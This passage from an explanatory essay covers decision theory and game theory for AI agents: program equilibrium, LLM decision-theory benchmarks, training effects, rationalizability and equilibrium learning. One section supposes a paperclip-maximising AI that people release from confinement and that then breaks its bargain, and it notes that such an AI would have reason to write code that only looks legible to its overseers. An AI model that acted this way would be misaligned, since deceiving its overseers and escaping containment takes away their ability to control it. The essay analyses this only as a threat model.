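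The third step is unfinished. If a program returns "defect" in some situation, that is a logical truth, just as it is a logical truth that 7 is odd. The agent therefore has to work out what would follow if a logical truth were false, and nobody has a complete account of how to do this. Some supporters use "logical decision theory" as a placeholder for whatever the correct finished theory turns out to be. The prediction that superintelligent agents would adopt it therefore assumes that this problem has a solution and that different agents would find the same one.

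### Programs that read each other's code

Agents can also cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma without giving up causal reasoning, if they can read each other's code. Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine two charitable funds that each have $10,000 to spend. Both value work on global warming at 2 units per dollar. Each also values cleaning up its own town's streets at 3 units per dollar, but doesn't value cleaning up the other town's. Each fund gets 40,000 units if both give to global warming work, and 30,000 if both clean up their own towns. If only one gives to global warming work, it gets 20,000 and the fund that cleans up its own town gets 50,000, so this is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

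Now suppose each fund hands the decision to a program, and each program can read the other's code before it chooses. Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games of this kind in 2004, and others had suggested the basic idea as early as 1984. In the simplest version, both funds submit this program:

- if the other program's code is identical to this program's code, cooperate;
- otherwise, defect.

Two copies of the program cooperate. If either fund submits any other program, its opponent defects, so neither fund can gain by changing its program alone. The pair of programs is a *program equilibrium*, which is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which the funds choose programs.

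This equilibrium is fragile, because an extra space in one program's code would make both defect. Two AI systems from different companies would never match exactly. A program could instead try to predict what its opponent will do, but if each program starts by running the other, neither ever finishes.

One way round this is for each program to search for a proof that the other will cooperate with it, cooperate if it finds one, and otherwise defect. Two such programs cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. This follows from a theorem of mathematical logic proved by Martin Löb. Let *S* be the statement "both programs cooperate". If *S* had a proof, each program would find it and cooperate, so *S* would be true. The programs' system of logic can prove this conditional. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if *S* is provable, then *S* is true" can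 also prove *S*. So both programs find a proof of *S* and cooperate. If the opponent always defects, there is no proof that it will cooperate (as long as the logic is consistent), so the program defects too.

The two programs can have different code, but they need to be able to prove things about each other, which would be very hard for systems as large and opaque as today's language models.

Oesterheld proposed a simpler alternative in 2019. His program cooperates 1 per cent of the time. Otherwise it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. When two such programs meet, each simulation starts another, but every level has a 1 per cent chance of stopping, so the chain ends after about 100 levels on average. The last program in the chain cooperates and all the others copy it. A program that always defects would earn 1.03 on average against this one (0.01 × 4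 + 0.99 × 1), compared with 3 for cooperating.

Game theorists can analyse all these programs with ordinary equilibrium concepts. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni uses such programs to dispute the idea that causal agents cannot avoid mutual defection. He quotes a 2016 paper by Andrew Critch, which claims that classical game theory is inadequate for programs that reason about each other's source code. DiGiovanni replies that a causal agent can submit a conditional program because the other program's response to reading it is an ordinary causal effect.

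However, Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that program equilibrium doesn't explain how the AI itself should reason. The funds' managers have to be rational enough to choose good programs. A theory of how an agent could work out for itself that it should cooperate would also be useful, and superrationality and logical decision theory are attempts at one.

### Whether causal agents would change themselves

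If one decision theory clearly served agents better than the others, capable agents might all adopt it. Supporters of logical decision theory give two reasons to think that theirs serves agents better.

First, causal agents have reason to alter themselves. Suppose a causal agent learns on Monday that a predictor will examine it on Tuesday and offer it Newcomb's boxes on Wednesday. If the agent rewrites its code on Monday so that it will one-box, it causes the predictor to fill the opaque box, so causal decision theory itself recommends the change. A causal agent that expects many such encounters might rewrite itself extensively.

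The second reason, from Soares, is that logical decision theorists earn more. In his example, Alice and Bob know that a market will offer them one of two trades, with equal probability. In one, Alice gains $1 million and Bob loses $1. In the other, Bob gains $1 million and Alice loses $1. They can't make side payments. If both agree to accept whichever trade comes up, each expects to gain $499,999.50. Soares thinks smart logical agents would simply accept, including the one who loses a dollar.

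DiGiovanni answers that a causal agent could commit in advance to accept either trade and get the same gains. If Bob has made no commitment and is about to lose a dollar, he has to believe that his decision is linked to Alice's in a way that makes accepting worthwhile. Sharing a decision theory isn't enough to establish that link.

A commenter on DiGiovanni's post objected that a causal agent that commits to all of this has in effect become a logical one. Another said that if causal agents often turn themselves into logical agents, causal decision theory is losing the competition. The disagreement is partly about labels, but a causal agent that has changed itself still differs from a logical one. On Monday, the causal agent has a reason to make itself one-box whenever a predictor examines it after the change, but not when the predictor examined it on Sunday, because nothing it does now can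 affect that prediction.

The difference also appears in a case called *counterfactual mugging*. A reliable predictor tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if it expects that the agent would have paid $100 on tails. An agent that can commit before the toss should agree to pay, since it expects to gain 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. An agent that first hears of the arrangement after the coin has landed tails would lose $100 by paying and gain nothing. DiGiovanni argues that competition would favour agents that make useful commitments in time and disfavour those that pay in cases like this one.

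In a commitment race, an agent's fair demand will not influence what the other agent demands if the other can't observe it. Past success with visible commitments gives neither agent a reason to think that its own restraint implies that the other will be restrained too.

### Whether Newcomb-like problems are common

How strongly competition would favour one theory also depends on how often the theories disagree in practice. Soares argues that Newcomb-like problems are everywhere, because people constantly leak information about how they make decisions. For example, a job candidate who is going to act boldly in an interview also has a confident manner, and the interviewer responds to it.

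DiGiovanni thinks ordinary causes explain this case. If the candidate resolves beforehand to be bold, her resolution makes her manner confident, which impresses the interviewer. If she has made no such resolution and notices that she is coming across as shy, a sudden bold answer can't change the impression she has already made. She also knows why she is giving the bold answer, so she learns nothing new from it about what kind of person she is. Philosophers call this reply the tickle defence. It requires only enough self-knowledge to remove most of the supposed evidence.

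The reply is less convincing for software, because different customers may send near-copies of the same system to negotiate with each other. Even a system that understands its own motives very well can then learn something about its counterpart from its own choice.

Even where the theories disagree, there may be no neutral way to decide which one performs better. One-boxers leave richer on average, so anyone who judges a theory by the average wealth of its followers will favour one-boxing. Two-boxers reply that the predictor rewarded one-boxers in advance, and that everyone who faced a given pair of boxes would have done better by taking both. Each side uses a measure that already assumes its own theory is right. DiGiovanni, who is sympathetic to one-boxing, says he had to be "dragged kicking and screaming" into accepting this.

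### What learning favours

AI systems acquire many of their habits through training, so the kind of training could matter more than any philosophical argument. In *value-based reinforcement learning*, a program tries different acts, estimates how much reward each one brings, and increasingly picks the act with the highest estimate. James Bell and colleagues showed in 2021 that, under some assumptions, such a program can settle only on a *ratifiable* policy. A policy is ratifiable if an agent that knows it follows the policy would expect no gain from departing from it. One-boxing is not ratifiable, because an agent that is sure it will one-box can also be sure that the million is there, and could then gain another $1,000 by taking both boxes.

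Suppose a program plays Newcomb's problem many times against a predictor that knows its general habits but can't foresee its occasional experiments. If the program usually one-boxes, the opaque box is full. When it experiments with two-boxing, it gets $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000, so it starts to two-box more often. Once it usually two-boxes, the predictor leaves the opaque box empty, and any experiment with one-boxing brings nothing instead of $1,000. The program settles on two-boxing and earns $1,000 a round, far less than the $1,000,000 it got when it usually one-boxed.

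Conitzer and Oesterheld cite several other training methods whose programs act more like evidential agents, so learning does not always favour causal decision theory.

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports a similar effect in a large language model. The researchers trained Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 on 32 stories in which it played a Prisoner's Dilemma against another instance of itself. In one, two stallholders at a fair each decided whether to hold their prices or cut them. If the model cooperated, it lost one point and its copy gained two. For each story, the researchers collected 16 answers, scored each by how it would do against the others, and reinforced those that scored above the group's average.

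This scoring always rewards defection. If half of the 16 answers cooperate, a cooperating answer averages about −0.07 points and a defecting one about 1.07. Yet each answer would get 1 point if all 16 cooperated and 0 if all defected. As in the Newcomb example, training pushed the model towards the choice that left every copy worse off.

The training also changed the model's answers about decision theory. When the researchers asked which theory was correct, the model was 3.4 times as likely as before to choose causal decision theory. When they asked whether cooperating with one's twin was irrational, it answered yes in 18 of 20 attempts, up from none. The researchers designed the experiment to make the effect easy to observe, and they think it very unlikely that companies would train commercial models in exactly this way. Still, the experiment shows that a system's decision theory can depend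 on how its developers score it during training, independently of how capable it is.

### How capable language models lean

In 2024 Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems that researchers can use to test whether a model's capability is linked to the decision theory it favours. The current version, DTBench, has 537 multiple-choice questions, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Of these, 407 test capability and have objectively correct answers, even when decision theories disagree about what to do. The other 130 ask about the model's attitudes, such as whether it recommends one-boxing. Someone guessing at random would get 40 per cent of the capability questions right.

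One capability question in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) is whether Alice, who is about to face Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, should buy and wear a sleep mask. To answer, a model has to recognize that not looking could help, because someone who would take both boxes on seeing the million might take only one if she couldn't see it, and the predictor would foresee that. An attitude question asks what an agent should do in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy that chooses later but doesn't observe the first choice.

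In the 2024 study, models that scored higher on the capability questions also gave more evidential answers to the attitude questions. This could have been because all the models leaned the same way and the more capable ones applied that leaning more accurately. To test this, the researchers compared capability and attitude questions about the same scenario. A model's overall ability still predicted its attitude after they controlled for how well it understood that scenario.

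Models have since become much better at the capability questions. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 gets 98 per cent of them right. More capable models are still less likely to favour causal answers. The benchmark's developers put the strength of this correlation at about 0.8 across all the models they tested, where 1 would be perfect. It is 0.97 for Anthropic's models but only about 0.55 for OpenAI's.

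This is the best evidence so far that capability leads agents away from causal decision theory, but it has other possible explanations. Among Anthropic's flagship models, attitudes correlate with release date as closely as with capability, so anything else that changed over time could be responsible. Newer models may have been trained on more text from LessWrong, where one-boxing was about nine times as popular as two-boxing in a 2013 survey. Some companies may also have trained their models on the output of other companies' models, which would spread attitudes from one developer's models to another's. jacktlab raises this possibility about DeepSeek and OpenAI in *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, and adds that the reasons a model states may not be its actual reasons.

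Models may also favour evidential decision theory partly because they understand it better than causal decision theory. In *Lielo valodas modeļu lēmumu teorētiskā uzvedība Ņūkomba tipa problēmās*, a University of Latvia thesis based on 5,760 answers, models favoured evidential decision theory 84 per cent of the time. They scored 93.8 per cent on questions about that theory but only 48.7 per cent on questions about causal decision theory. Better understanding can't be the whole explanation for a model like Fable 5, which makes very few mistakes about either theory.

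The benchmark also provides little evidence about whether capable models prefer evidential or logical decision theory, because the two agree on most of its questions. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* reports that Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each chose functional decision theory 100 times out of 100 when asked directly which theory is correct. Models' behaviour doesn't always fit that theory. Cooper looked at 17 questions on which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, did not fully agree with the evidential answer. She thinks functional decision theory gives the same answer as evidential decision theory on 13 of them, so a preference for functional decision theory would not explain those departures.

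Some attitude questions measure more than views on decision theory. In one, an AI assistant notices that a program its user wrote will learn to act more like a causal agent than an evidential one, and the question is whether the assistant must warn her. Opus 4.7 answered no all four times. The benchmark counts this as the causal answer, but someone who rejects causal decision theory could easily agree with it.

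The wording of the question also matters. In one informal test, Fable 5 took both boxes by default but took only one when told to ignore what most philosophers think. A model with a settled decision theory wouldn't change its answer for that reason, but one guessing what the questioner wanted might.

### Why a shared decision theory would not make agents generous

Supporters of logical decision theory reject the inference, which people sometimes make, that agents following it would be kind to each other or even to humans. A paperclip maximiser that follows the theory cooperates with its copy only because it gets more paperclips that way. It defects if the other party will cooperate regardless, like the painted rock.

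Suppose some people have such an AI locked in a computer and offer to release it in return for half of the universe's resources. Once free, the AI can keep the bargain or take everything. Keeping the bargain serves its goal only if the people would have left it locked up if it were going to cheat. If they looked at its code, failed to understand it and released it on a guess, they would have released it even if it were going to cheat. The AI would then gain nothing by keeping the bargain and would lose half the paperclips it could have made.

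The conditional programs described earlier cooperate because each can tell what the other will do. An AI that would keep its word has a reason to make its code easy to understand. People would still need to distinguish that code from code that only looks easy to understand, which an AI that intends to cheat has a reason to write. Logical decision theory could therefore help superintelligent agents cooperate if they can examine each other, without helping anyone who can't.

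The AI might still do better by keeping its word if it expected to meet many powerful agents that punish anyone who exploits the helpless. Supporters of the theory doubt that enough such agents exist, or that they would reward it enough to make up for half a universe of paperclips.

### Whether competition would make agents' goals alike

Agents might come to share more than a way of deciding. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* that competition could push them towards nearly the same utility function, meaning the measure of value that each agent tries to maximise. An agent might change its own goals to make its promises believable. If it came to value honesty for its own sake, and others could see this, they would trust it more, and it might achieve more of what it originally wanted.

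An agent far more powerful than everyone else would have no reason to do this. But Miller and colleagues think that nearly all of an agent's original goals would disappear in an environment that meets four conditions:

- many AI systems compete for the limited resources they need to survive;
- a system slightly less competitive than its neighbours dies;
- all the systems have the same technology;
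- they don't coordinate to reduce the competition.

In one thought experiment, each system meets another every day, and they can cooperate only by showing each other what they value. A system gets more resources the more weight it gives to being a good partner and the less it gives to paperclips or anything else. A system that keeps even slightly more of its old goal than its rivals falls behind and dies. The survivors care about almost nothing except influencing other agents in ways that help their own survival.

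The conclusion follows fairly directly from the conditions, but the fourth condition is doubtful for agents that understand game theory. All of them would prefer an agreement that let each keep, say, half of its original goals. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that the agents might reach such an agreement, and that partly observing each other's goals would make it easier to keep. They also note that it could fail if an agent secretly changed its goals in a way that only one neighbour could see.

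Agents with nearly identical utility functions can still make incompatible choices. Two systems that each care about their own survival want the same resources. In an example from Miller and colleagues, an agent bargaining over $100 alters itself to find anything less than $80 intolerable. This will probably work against an ordinary opponent, but two agents that have both altered themselves this way get nothing.

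## What theorems say about rational agents reaching equilibrium

Arguments about highly capable agents often assume that they would at least reach a Nash equilibrium, even if a bad one. Players might reach one by reasoning about each other before they play or by observing each other over many rounds. Game theorists have proved theorems about both routes. Each route requires more than rationality, and greater intelligence meets only some of the additional requirements.

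### What players can deduce from each other's rationality

In this literature, a rational player assigns probabilities to what the others will do and chooses the strategy with the highest expected payoff given those probabilities. Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, and Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, independently concluded that if every player's rationality were common knowledge, the players would choose *rationalizable* strategies, which need not form a Nash equilibrium.

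*Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria* defines rationalizability in steps for two players. A strategy is justifiable if it is the best choice given some belief about what the other player will do. It is rationalizable if that belief allows only for justifiable strategies by the other player, the beliefs behind those strategies allow only for justifiable strategies by the first player, and so on without end.

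In Bernheim's example, one player, whom we can call Rowena, chooses a row and the other, Colin, chooses a column. Rowena's payoff comes first:

| | *b*₁ | *b*₂ | *b*₃ | *b*₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ***a*₁** | 0, 7 | 2, 5 | 7, 0 | 0, 1 |
| ***a*₂** | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | 5, 2 | 0, 1 |
| ***a*₃** | 7, 0 | 2, 5 | 0, 7 | 0, 1 |
| ***a*₄** | 0, 0 | 0, −2 | 0, 0 | 10, −1 |

Colin never has a reason to choose *b*₄, because tossing a coin between *b*₁ and *b*₃ gives him a higher average payoff whatever Rowena does. Rowena can work this out, so she has no reason to choose *a*₄, which benefits her only against *b*₄.

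No more strategies can be eliminated. Rowena can justify *a*₁ by expecting Colin to choose *b*₃. Colin would choose *b*₃ if he expected *a*₃, she would choose *a*₃ if she expected *b*₁, and he would choose *b*₁ if he expected *a*₁, which is where the chain began. All four of these strategies are therefore rationalizable, although the only equilibrium is *a*₂ and *b*₂, which gives each player 3.

If the players kept to those four strategies and outguessed each other equally often, they would average 3.5 each. Bernheim suggests that two aggressive players might prefer this to the equilibrium. But this pattern of play isn't stable, because either player could earn 5 by switching to their second strategy, whichever of the two strategies the other player used.

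A similar chain of beliefs can justify either strategy in Chicken, so a crash is consistent with common knowledge that both drivers are rational.

Bernheim thought that something other than rationality had to lead players to expect the same equilibrium. An agreement before the game might create that shared expectation, but a player could rationally break the agreement if she expected the other to break it. Custom might also create one, but players' customs can differ. In his version of Schelling's question about meeting in New York, locals go to Grand Central Station and tourists go to the Empire State Building. If a local has to meet a tourist, and each knows the other's habit, neither place stands out.

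*Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium* (Levi, 1998) summarises a related argument by the statistician Joseph Kadane and his colleague Patrick Larkey. Under expected utility theory, players should do what is best given the probabilities they assign to other people's choices, but no standard of rationality determines what those probabilities should be. Whether an opponent is rational, or thinks that you are, is an empirical question. A more intelligent player still needs evidence about an opponent, though it can learn more from the same evidence.

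Rationality is enough to reach equilibrium in some games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is the only justifiable strategy. Now suppose that two producers each decide how much to sell, costs are zero, and the price is 120 minus the total amount sold. If the rival sells *x*, a producer earns most by selling 60 − *x*/2, so neither should sell more than 60. A producer who knows this about its rival should sell at least 30, and one who knows its rival will sell at least 30 should sell no more than 45. Each step halves the remaining range, which converges on the equilibrium of 40 each.

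Reasoning leads to equilibrium here because each producer's best choice moves only half as far as its rival's choice. Bernheim proved that common knowledge of rationality leads to a single equilibrium whenever players' best choices move sufficiently less than their rivals' choices. More intelligent players would get through the steps of this reasoning faster. But in the games Bernheim studied, where choices vary smoothly, if there is more than one equilibrium then infinitely many strategies are rationalizable, so even perfect reasoning leaves players with too many options.

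### The extra conditions for equilibrium

Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, worked out what players would have to know for an equilibrium to follow. In the simplest case, each player is rational and knows what the others will do. Each choice is then a best response to the others, so the choices form an equilibrium.

Players are usually uncertain about each other's choices, so Aumann and Brandenburger study the players' beliefs instead. They treat a mixed strategy as one player's uncertainty about what another will do, rather than as a deliberate coin toss. If Colin thinks there is an even chance that Rowena will dare, his belief counts as her mixed strategy, even if she has already made up her mind.

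By their theorem, two players' beliefs form a Nash equilibrium if each player knows the payoffs, knows that the other player is rational, and knows what the other player believes about the first player's choice.

To see why, suppose Colin thinks Rowena might choose some strategy. He knows that she is rational, what her payoffs are, and what she expects of him, so the strategy must be a best response to what she expects. The same applies to every strategy she thinks he might choose, so each player's beliefs include only best responses to the other's beliefs.

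The theorem rules out the crash between two drivers who each put the chance of the other daring at 40 per cent. If either driver knew the other's belief, they would know the other was going to dare, and would no longer put the chance at 40 per cent. But the theorem doesn't rule out every crash. If each driver puts the chance at one half, and each knows that the other does too, their beliefs form the mixed equilibrium and meet all the conditions. Daring and yielding are then equally good for both drivers, so both may still dare and crash.

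The philosopher Gibbard (1992) takes a similar view of such games in *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*. He asks why the correct theory of rationality shouldn't approve of more than one choice. If it did, an opponent who knew the theory and knew that a player was rational would still not know what that player would do.

Aumann and Brandenburger's result for two players doesn't require common knowledge. In one of their examples, Rowena and Colin get 2 each if both choose one option, 1 each if both choose the other, and nothing if their choices differ. Each knows that the other will choose the option worth 1, so each chooses it too. They are in equilibrium, even though Rowena thinks there is an even chance that Colin is unsure what she will do. They would each have got 2 if both had chosen the other option.

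With three or more players, the conditions are stricter:

- Each player knows the payoffs and knows that the others are rational.
- Everyone's beliefs about everyone else's choices are common knowledge.
- The players have a *common prior*, which means that their beliefs differ only because they have different information.

An example with a third player, Matt, shows why the last condition matters. Rowena and Colin play matching pennies. Matt can either take 2 points or bet that their coins will match, which pays 3 if they do and nothing if they don't. All three agree that each coin is equally likely to be heads or tails. Rowena and Colin see no link between the coins, but Matt thinks they are linked and will match three times out of four. He expects 2.25 points from the bet, so he takes it. Even if all of these beliefs and everyone's rationality are common knowledge, the beliefs don't form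 an equilibrium, because if Rowena and Colin choose independently, the bet is worth only 1.5 points and Matt should turn it down.

Aumann and Brandenburger also give an example in which the players have a common prior but their beliefs don't form an equilibrium. This happens even though the players know each other's beliefs, know that they know them, and so on up to any chosen finite number of levels.

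The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Players can reach an equilibrium by accident while knowing very little, and the chimpanzees described earlier came very close to one without knowing each other's payoffs.

A player may sometimes know what another believes. In an example from Aumann and Brandenburger, a customer buying a car knows what statistics the salesman has seen about how customers bargain, so she knows what he expects of her. An AI system that could read another's code might know much more about the other's beliefs. Intelligence would help it interpret the code, but only if the other system gave it access.

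A common prior is harder to get from intelligence. Two agents can draw every correct conclusion from their evidence and still disagree because they started from different probabilities. Copies of the same program would start from the same probabilities, but because of their shared origin rather than their intelligence.

### Guessing two thirds of the average

The number-guessing game that Gill and Prowse's students played shows how much depends on what players believe about each other. In the best-known version, everyone again chooses a number from 0 to 100, but the target is two thirds of the average instead of 70 per cent. The average can't be more than 100, so the target can't be more than 66.7, and choosing 66.7 is never worse than choosing a higher number.

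If everyone realises this, the average can't be more than 66.7 and the target can't be more than 44.4. If everyone realises that too, the target can't be more than 29.6. After *k* steps, the highest number left is 100 × (2/3)ᵏ. It falls below 1 at the twelfth step and continues towards 0, which is the only equilibrium.

This argument assumes slightly more than common knowledge of rationality. If everyone else chooses 90, a player who chooses 70 wins, so 70 isn't strictly irrational. The players must also be cautious enough to avoid any number that could do worse than another but never better. Pearce proposed a stronger form of rationalizability for players known to be both cautious and rational.

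Bernheim describes a more extreme game, suggested by the economist Mark Machina, in which two players each name a positive whole number and the lower number wins. The only sensible choice is 1. Yet a player could justify naming 1,000 by expecting the other to name 1,001. The other player could justify 1,001 by expecting 1,002, and so on forever.

Real players don't get far down the chain of reasoning at first. In experiments that Rosemarie Nagel published in 1995, people playing the two-thirds game for the first time chose about 37 on average. Many chose numbers near 33 or 22. Someone who expects the others to choose at random, and so to average 50, should choose about 33, and someone who expects the others to think of this should choose about 22.

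Antoni Bosch-Domènech and colleagues reported in 2002 on contests run through newspapers, including the *Financial Times*, with thousands of entries. The average entry ranged from about 19 to 25. Game theorists who took part in such experiments chose lower numbers than most people, but their average was also well above 0.

Choosing 0 would have lost in all of the newspaper contests. If the average is 19, the target is about 12.7, and anyone who chose 13 beats everyone who chose 0. Choosing 0 can also lose when most players know the theory. Suppose nine in ten players choose 0 and the rest choose 50. The average is 5 and the target is about 3.3, so a newcomer to a large group would win by choosing 3.

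A highly intelligent player would see immediately that 0 is the equilibrium, but it would choose 0 only if it thought nearly all the others would too. Greater intelligence removes the difficulty of thinking through the steps, but even equally capable players will be uncertain about what the others will choose unless they know enough about each other.

### Learning to predict the other players

Players who can't deduce what others will do might learn it from experience. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) give the example of someone playing rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who has usually chosen rock. The natural response is to choose paper rather than to randomise, which is the equilibrium strategy. If both players respond to past play in this way, will they reach equilibrium?

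Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that they will, under these assumptions:

- The players repeat the same game without end and see each other's moves.
- Each knows its own payoffs.
- Each maximises its expected payoffs given its beliefs, with later rounds counting for less.
- Each player's beliefs give some probability, however small, to the strategies that the others are actually using.

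The last assumption is called a *grain of truth*. If it holds, after enough rounds the players almost certainly behave very nearly as they would in an approximate equilibrium, in which nobody could gain more than a tiny amount by changing strategy. The players don't have to know each other's payoffs or assume that the others are rational.

The grain of truth matters because evidence can't raise a probability of zero. Suppose a player assumes that her opponent chooses heads or tails by tossing a coin with some fixed bias, when in fact he alternates between them. After a thousand rounds she will be sure that the coin is fair and will still predict each move no better than chance. If she had given even a small probability to alternation, she would have quickly learned the pattern.

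To see how quickly this happens, suppose the opponent's strategy involves no randomness and the player gave it a starting probability of one in a million. Each time she gives his actual move a probability of one half or less, the probability she assigns to his true strategy at least doubles. That can happen at most 19 times, because 20 doublings would take it past 1. A more intelligent player can consider more strategies and so is less likely to leave out the true one.

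*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example of the theorem. Two players repeat a Prisoner's Dilemma, and each assumes that the other will cooperate until some particular round, or until someone defects, and then defect forever. The best reply to such an opponent is to plan to defect slightly earlier, or never. That reply is a strategy of the same kind, so each player's beliefs contain a grain of truth, and the players end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever. Both outcomes are equilibria, so the theorem doesn't determine which one they reach.

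The example breaks down if the players also allow for tit for tat, in which a player copies the other's last move, because the best reply is then no longer among the strategies they are considering. Leike and colleagues regard this as typical, because a player that reasons about a set of possible opponents usually has to be more powerful than any of them, and two players can't each be more powerful than the other.

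### Why players can't learn to predict everything

In 1997 John Nachbar proved that this difficulty is a general one in games like matching pennies. Wyeth and colleagues summarise his result as a list of four properties that no set of strategies can have all at once:

- *Learnability*: each player learns to predict any opponent who uses a strategy in the set.
- *Caution and symmetry*: if a strategy is in the set, so are simple variations on it, such as the same strategy with heads and tails swapped.
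- *Purity*: for any strategy that randomises, the set includes a similar one that doesn't.
- *Consistency*: each player has a strategy in the set that is at least nearly a best response to what it believes.

In a simplified version of the argument, Rowena wants the coins to match, and her strategy is in the set and involves no randomness. By symmetry, the set also includes a strategy for Colin that always makes the opposite move to hers. By learnability, she must eventually be able to predict this strategy's moves, and she will then match them. But those moves are always the opposite of hers, so she can't match them, and the four properties can't all hold.

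This argument doesn't depend on how fast or how well Rowena thinks. If she became more intelligent, her strategy and the strategy that does the opposite would both become more elaborate.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young described a different obstacle in 2001. In matching pennies, the equilibrium requires both players to be unpredictable, but a rational player is willing to randomise only if heads and tails are worth exactly the same to it. If each payoff differs from its usual value by a tiny random amount, such as a thousandth of a point, the chance that a player will value the two options exactly equally is zero, so the player will prefer one of them.

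If neither player randomises, each move follows from what has happened so far. A player who learned to predict the other's moves would win every round, but they can't both win every round. The players therefore either fail to learn to predict each other or fail to act on what they have learned. Foster and Young showed that, for almost any such disturbance to the payoffs, rational players won't converge to an equilibrium.

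Players may be able to get around this problem by accepting that they can't predict each other perfectly. In practice, an opponent whose moves look random may be equivalent to one whose moves are random. The theorems are about exact prediction in the long run, so they don't imply that capable players would do badly in the meantime.

### Adjusting without predicting

Players can also improve without modeling each other. In 2000 Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell described a procedure that uses only a player's own payoffs and a record of past moves. The player calculates its regret, which is how much more it would have earned by making some other choice every time it made its latest one. It then switches to that other choice with a probability proportional to the regret.

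Suppose a driver has played Chicken 100 times with the payoffs used earlier. She dared in 40 of those rounds, and the other driver also dared in 30 of the 40. If she had yielded in all 40, she would have gained 1 point in each of those 30 rounds and lost 1 point in each of the other 10. Her regret is therefore 20 points, or 0.2 per round. If she dared in the last round, she may now switch to yielding, whereas with no regret she would keep daring.

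Hart and Mas-Colell proved that if every player uses this procedure, the long-run frequencies of their combined choices approach the set of *correlated equilibria*, a broader kind of equilibrium that Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. In Chicken, for example, a traffic signal might pick one of three outcomes with equal probability: both drivers yield, only the first dares, or only the second dares. It shows each driver only their own instruction.

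A driver told to dare knows that the other will yield, so daring earns 4 points and yielding earns 3. A driver told to yield thinks the other is equally likely to yield or dare. Yielding then earns an average of ½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2 points, and daring earns ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2. Neither driver can gain by disobeying, the cars never crash, and each driver averages about 2.67 points, compared with 2 in the mixed Nash equilibrium.

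In Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem, the players' shared history of play coordinates them in place of a traffic signal, because each player's next move depends on it. The procedure needs very little intelligence, which supports the hope that capable agents would reach some kind of equilibrium. But every Nash equilibrium, including the bad ones, is also a correlated equilibrium, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a good result. The players' behaviour may also keep moving within the set of correlated equilibria instead of settling on one.

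Hart and Mas-Colell's 2003 result about Nash equilibrium is less encouraging. They studied *uncoupled* rules, in which each player gradually adjusts its strategy without using the other players' payoffs. They proved that no uncoupled rule that takes account only of the players' current strategies leads to a Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games with a single equilibrium.

An agent that could work out what others want wouldn't have to follow an uncoupled rule, so greater intelligence might remove this obstacle. But Jason Milionis and colleagues showed in 2023 that another obstacle remains even if the rule can use everybody's payoffs. For some games, no rule can reach an equilibrium from every starting point if it turns the players' current strategies smoothly into their next ones and leaves them unchanged at equilibrium.

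That proof uses unusual games in which a small change to the payoffs would alter the set of equilibria. Milionis and colleagues also have a result for approximate equilibria that applies to a wider range of games. But both results are about gradual adjustment, and very capable players might instead compute an equilibrium and play it from the start, provided they all computed the same one.

### How hard it is to compute an equilibrium

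Nash's theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists but doesn't provide a quick way to find it. One method for two players is to guess which strategies each player uses with positive probability, then solve equations to see whether the guess works. There are about a million possible guesses when each player has 10 strategies, and about 10³⁰ when each has 50.

With this method, giving each player one more strategy roughly quadruples the work. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only about five more strategies per player in the same time. Better methods exist, but nobody has found one that is fast for every game.

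In 2009, Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou gave a reason for this by showing that finding a Nash equilibrium is as hard as any problem in a class called PPAD. A typical problem in this class involves an enormous network of one-way paths that never branch or merge. The task is to find the end of a path, given the start of one. An end must exist, but following the path step by step could take longer than the age of the universe, and no general shortcut is known.

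Their proof covered games with three or more players, and Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng extended it to games with two. A fast method for finding equilibria would also yield fast methods for every other problem in the class. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists, but nobody has proved that it doesn't.

The result applies to the hardest cases as games get larger. Two-player zero-sum games and correlated equilibria are much easier to solve, because fast methods exist for both. A person can solve Chicken with a line of algebra. Any particular game gets easier as ability grows, and a superintelligent agent could solve many that people can't. But a negotiation over many issues, offers and threats could have more strategies than any physical computer could list. An agent would have to simplify such a game first, and two agents might simplify it differently.

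### Agents that model their equals

Faster computers don't help predict an opponent who has equally fast computers. Gibbard illustrates this with *ampeh*, a game girls play in Ghana. Two players clap, then jump and each land on one foot. One player wants them to land on the same foot, and the other wants them to land on different feet.

Gibbard imagines two robots, Amma and Akua, playing it. Each can read the other's program, and neither can randomise. If Amma could predict Akua's move before the clap, she would match it, and if Akua could predict Amma's, she would avoid the match. They can't both succeed, so at least one of them can't predict the other's move in time, even though she can read the other's program. Gibbard concludes that there is no ideally powerful algorithm, because for every algorithm there is a more powerful one. Upgrading both robots would not change this.

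Leike and colleagues found a way around the problem in theory, using a hypothetical device called a *reflective oracle*. A program can ask the oracle whether the probability that another program outputs 1 is above a given value. The other program may use the same oracle, so the oracle sometimes has to answer questions that depend on its own answers.

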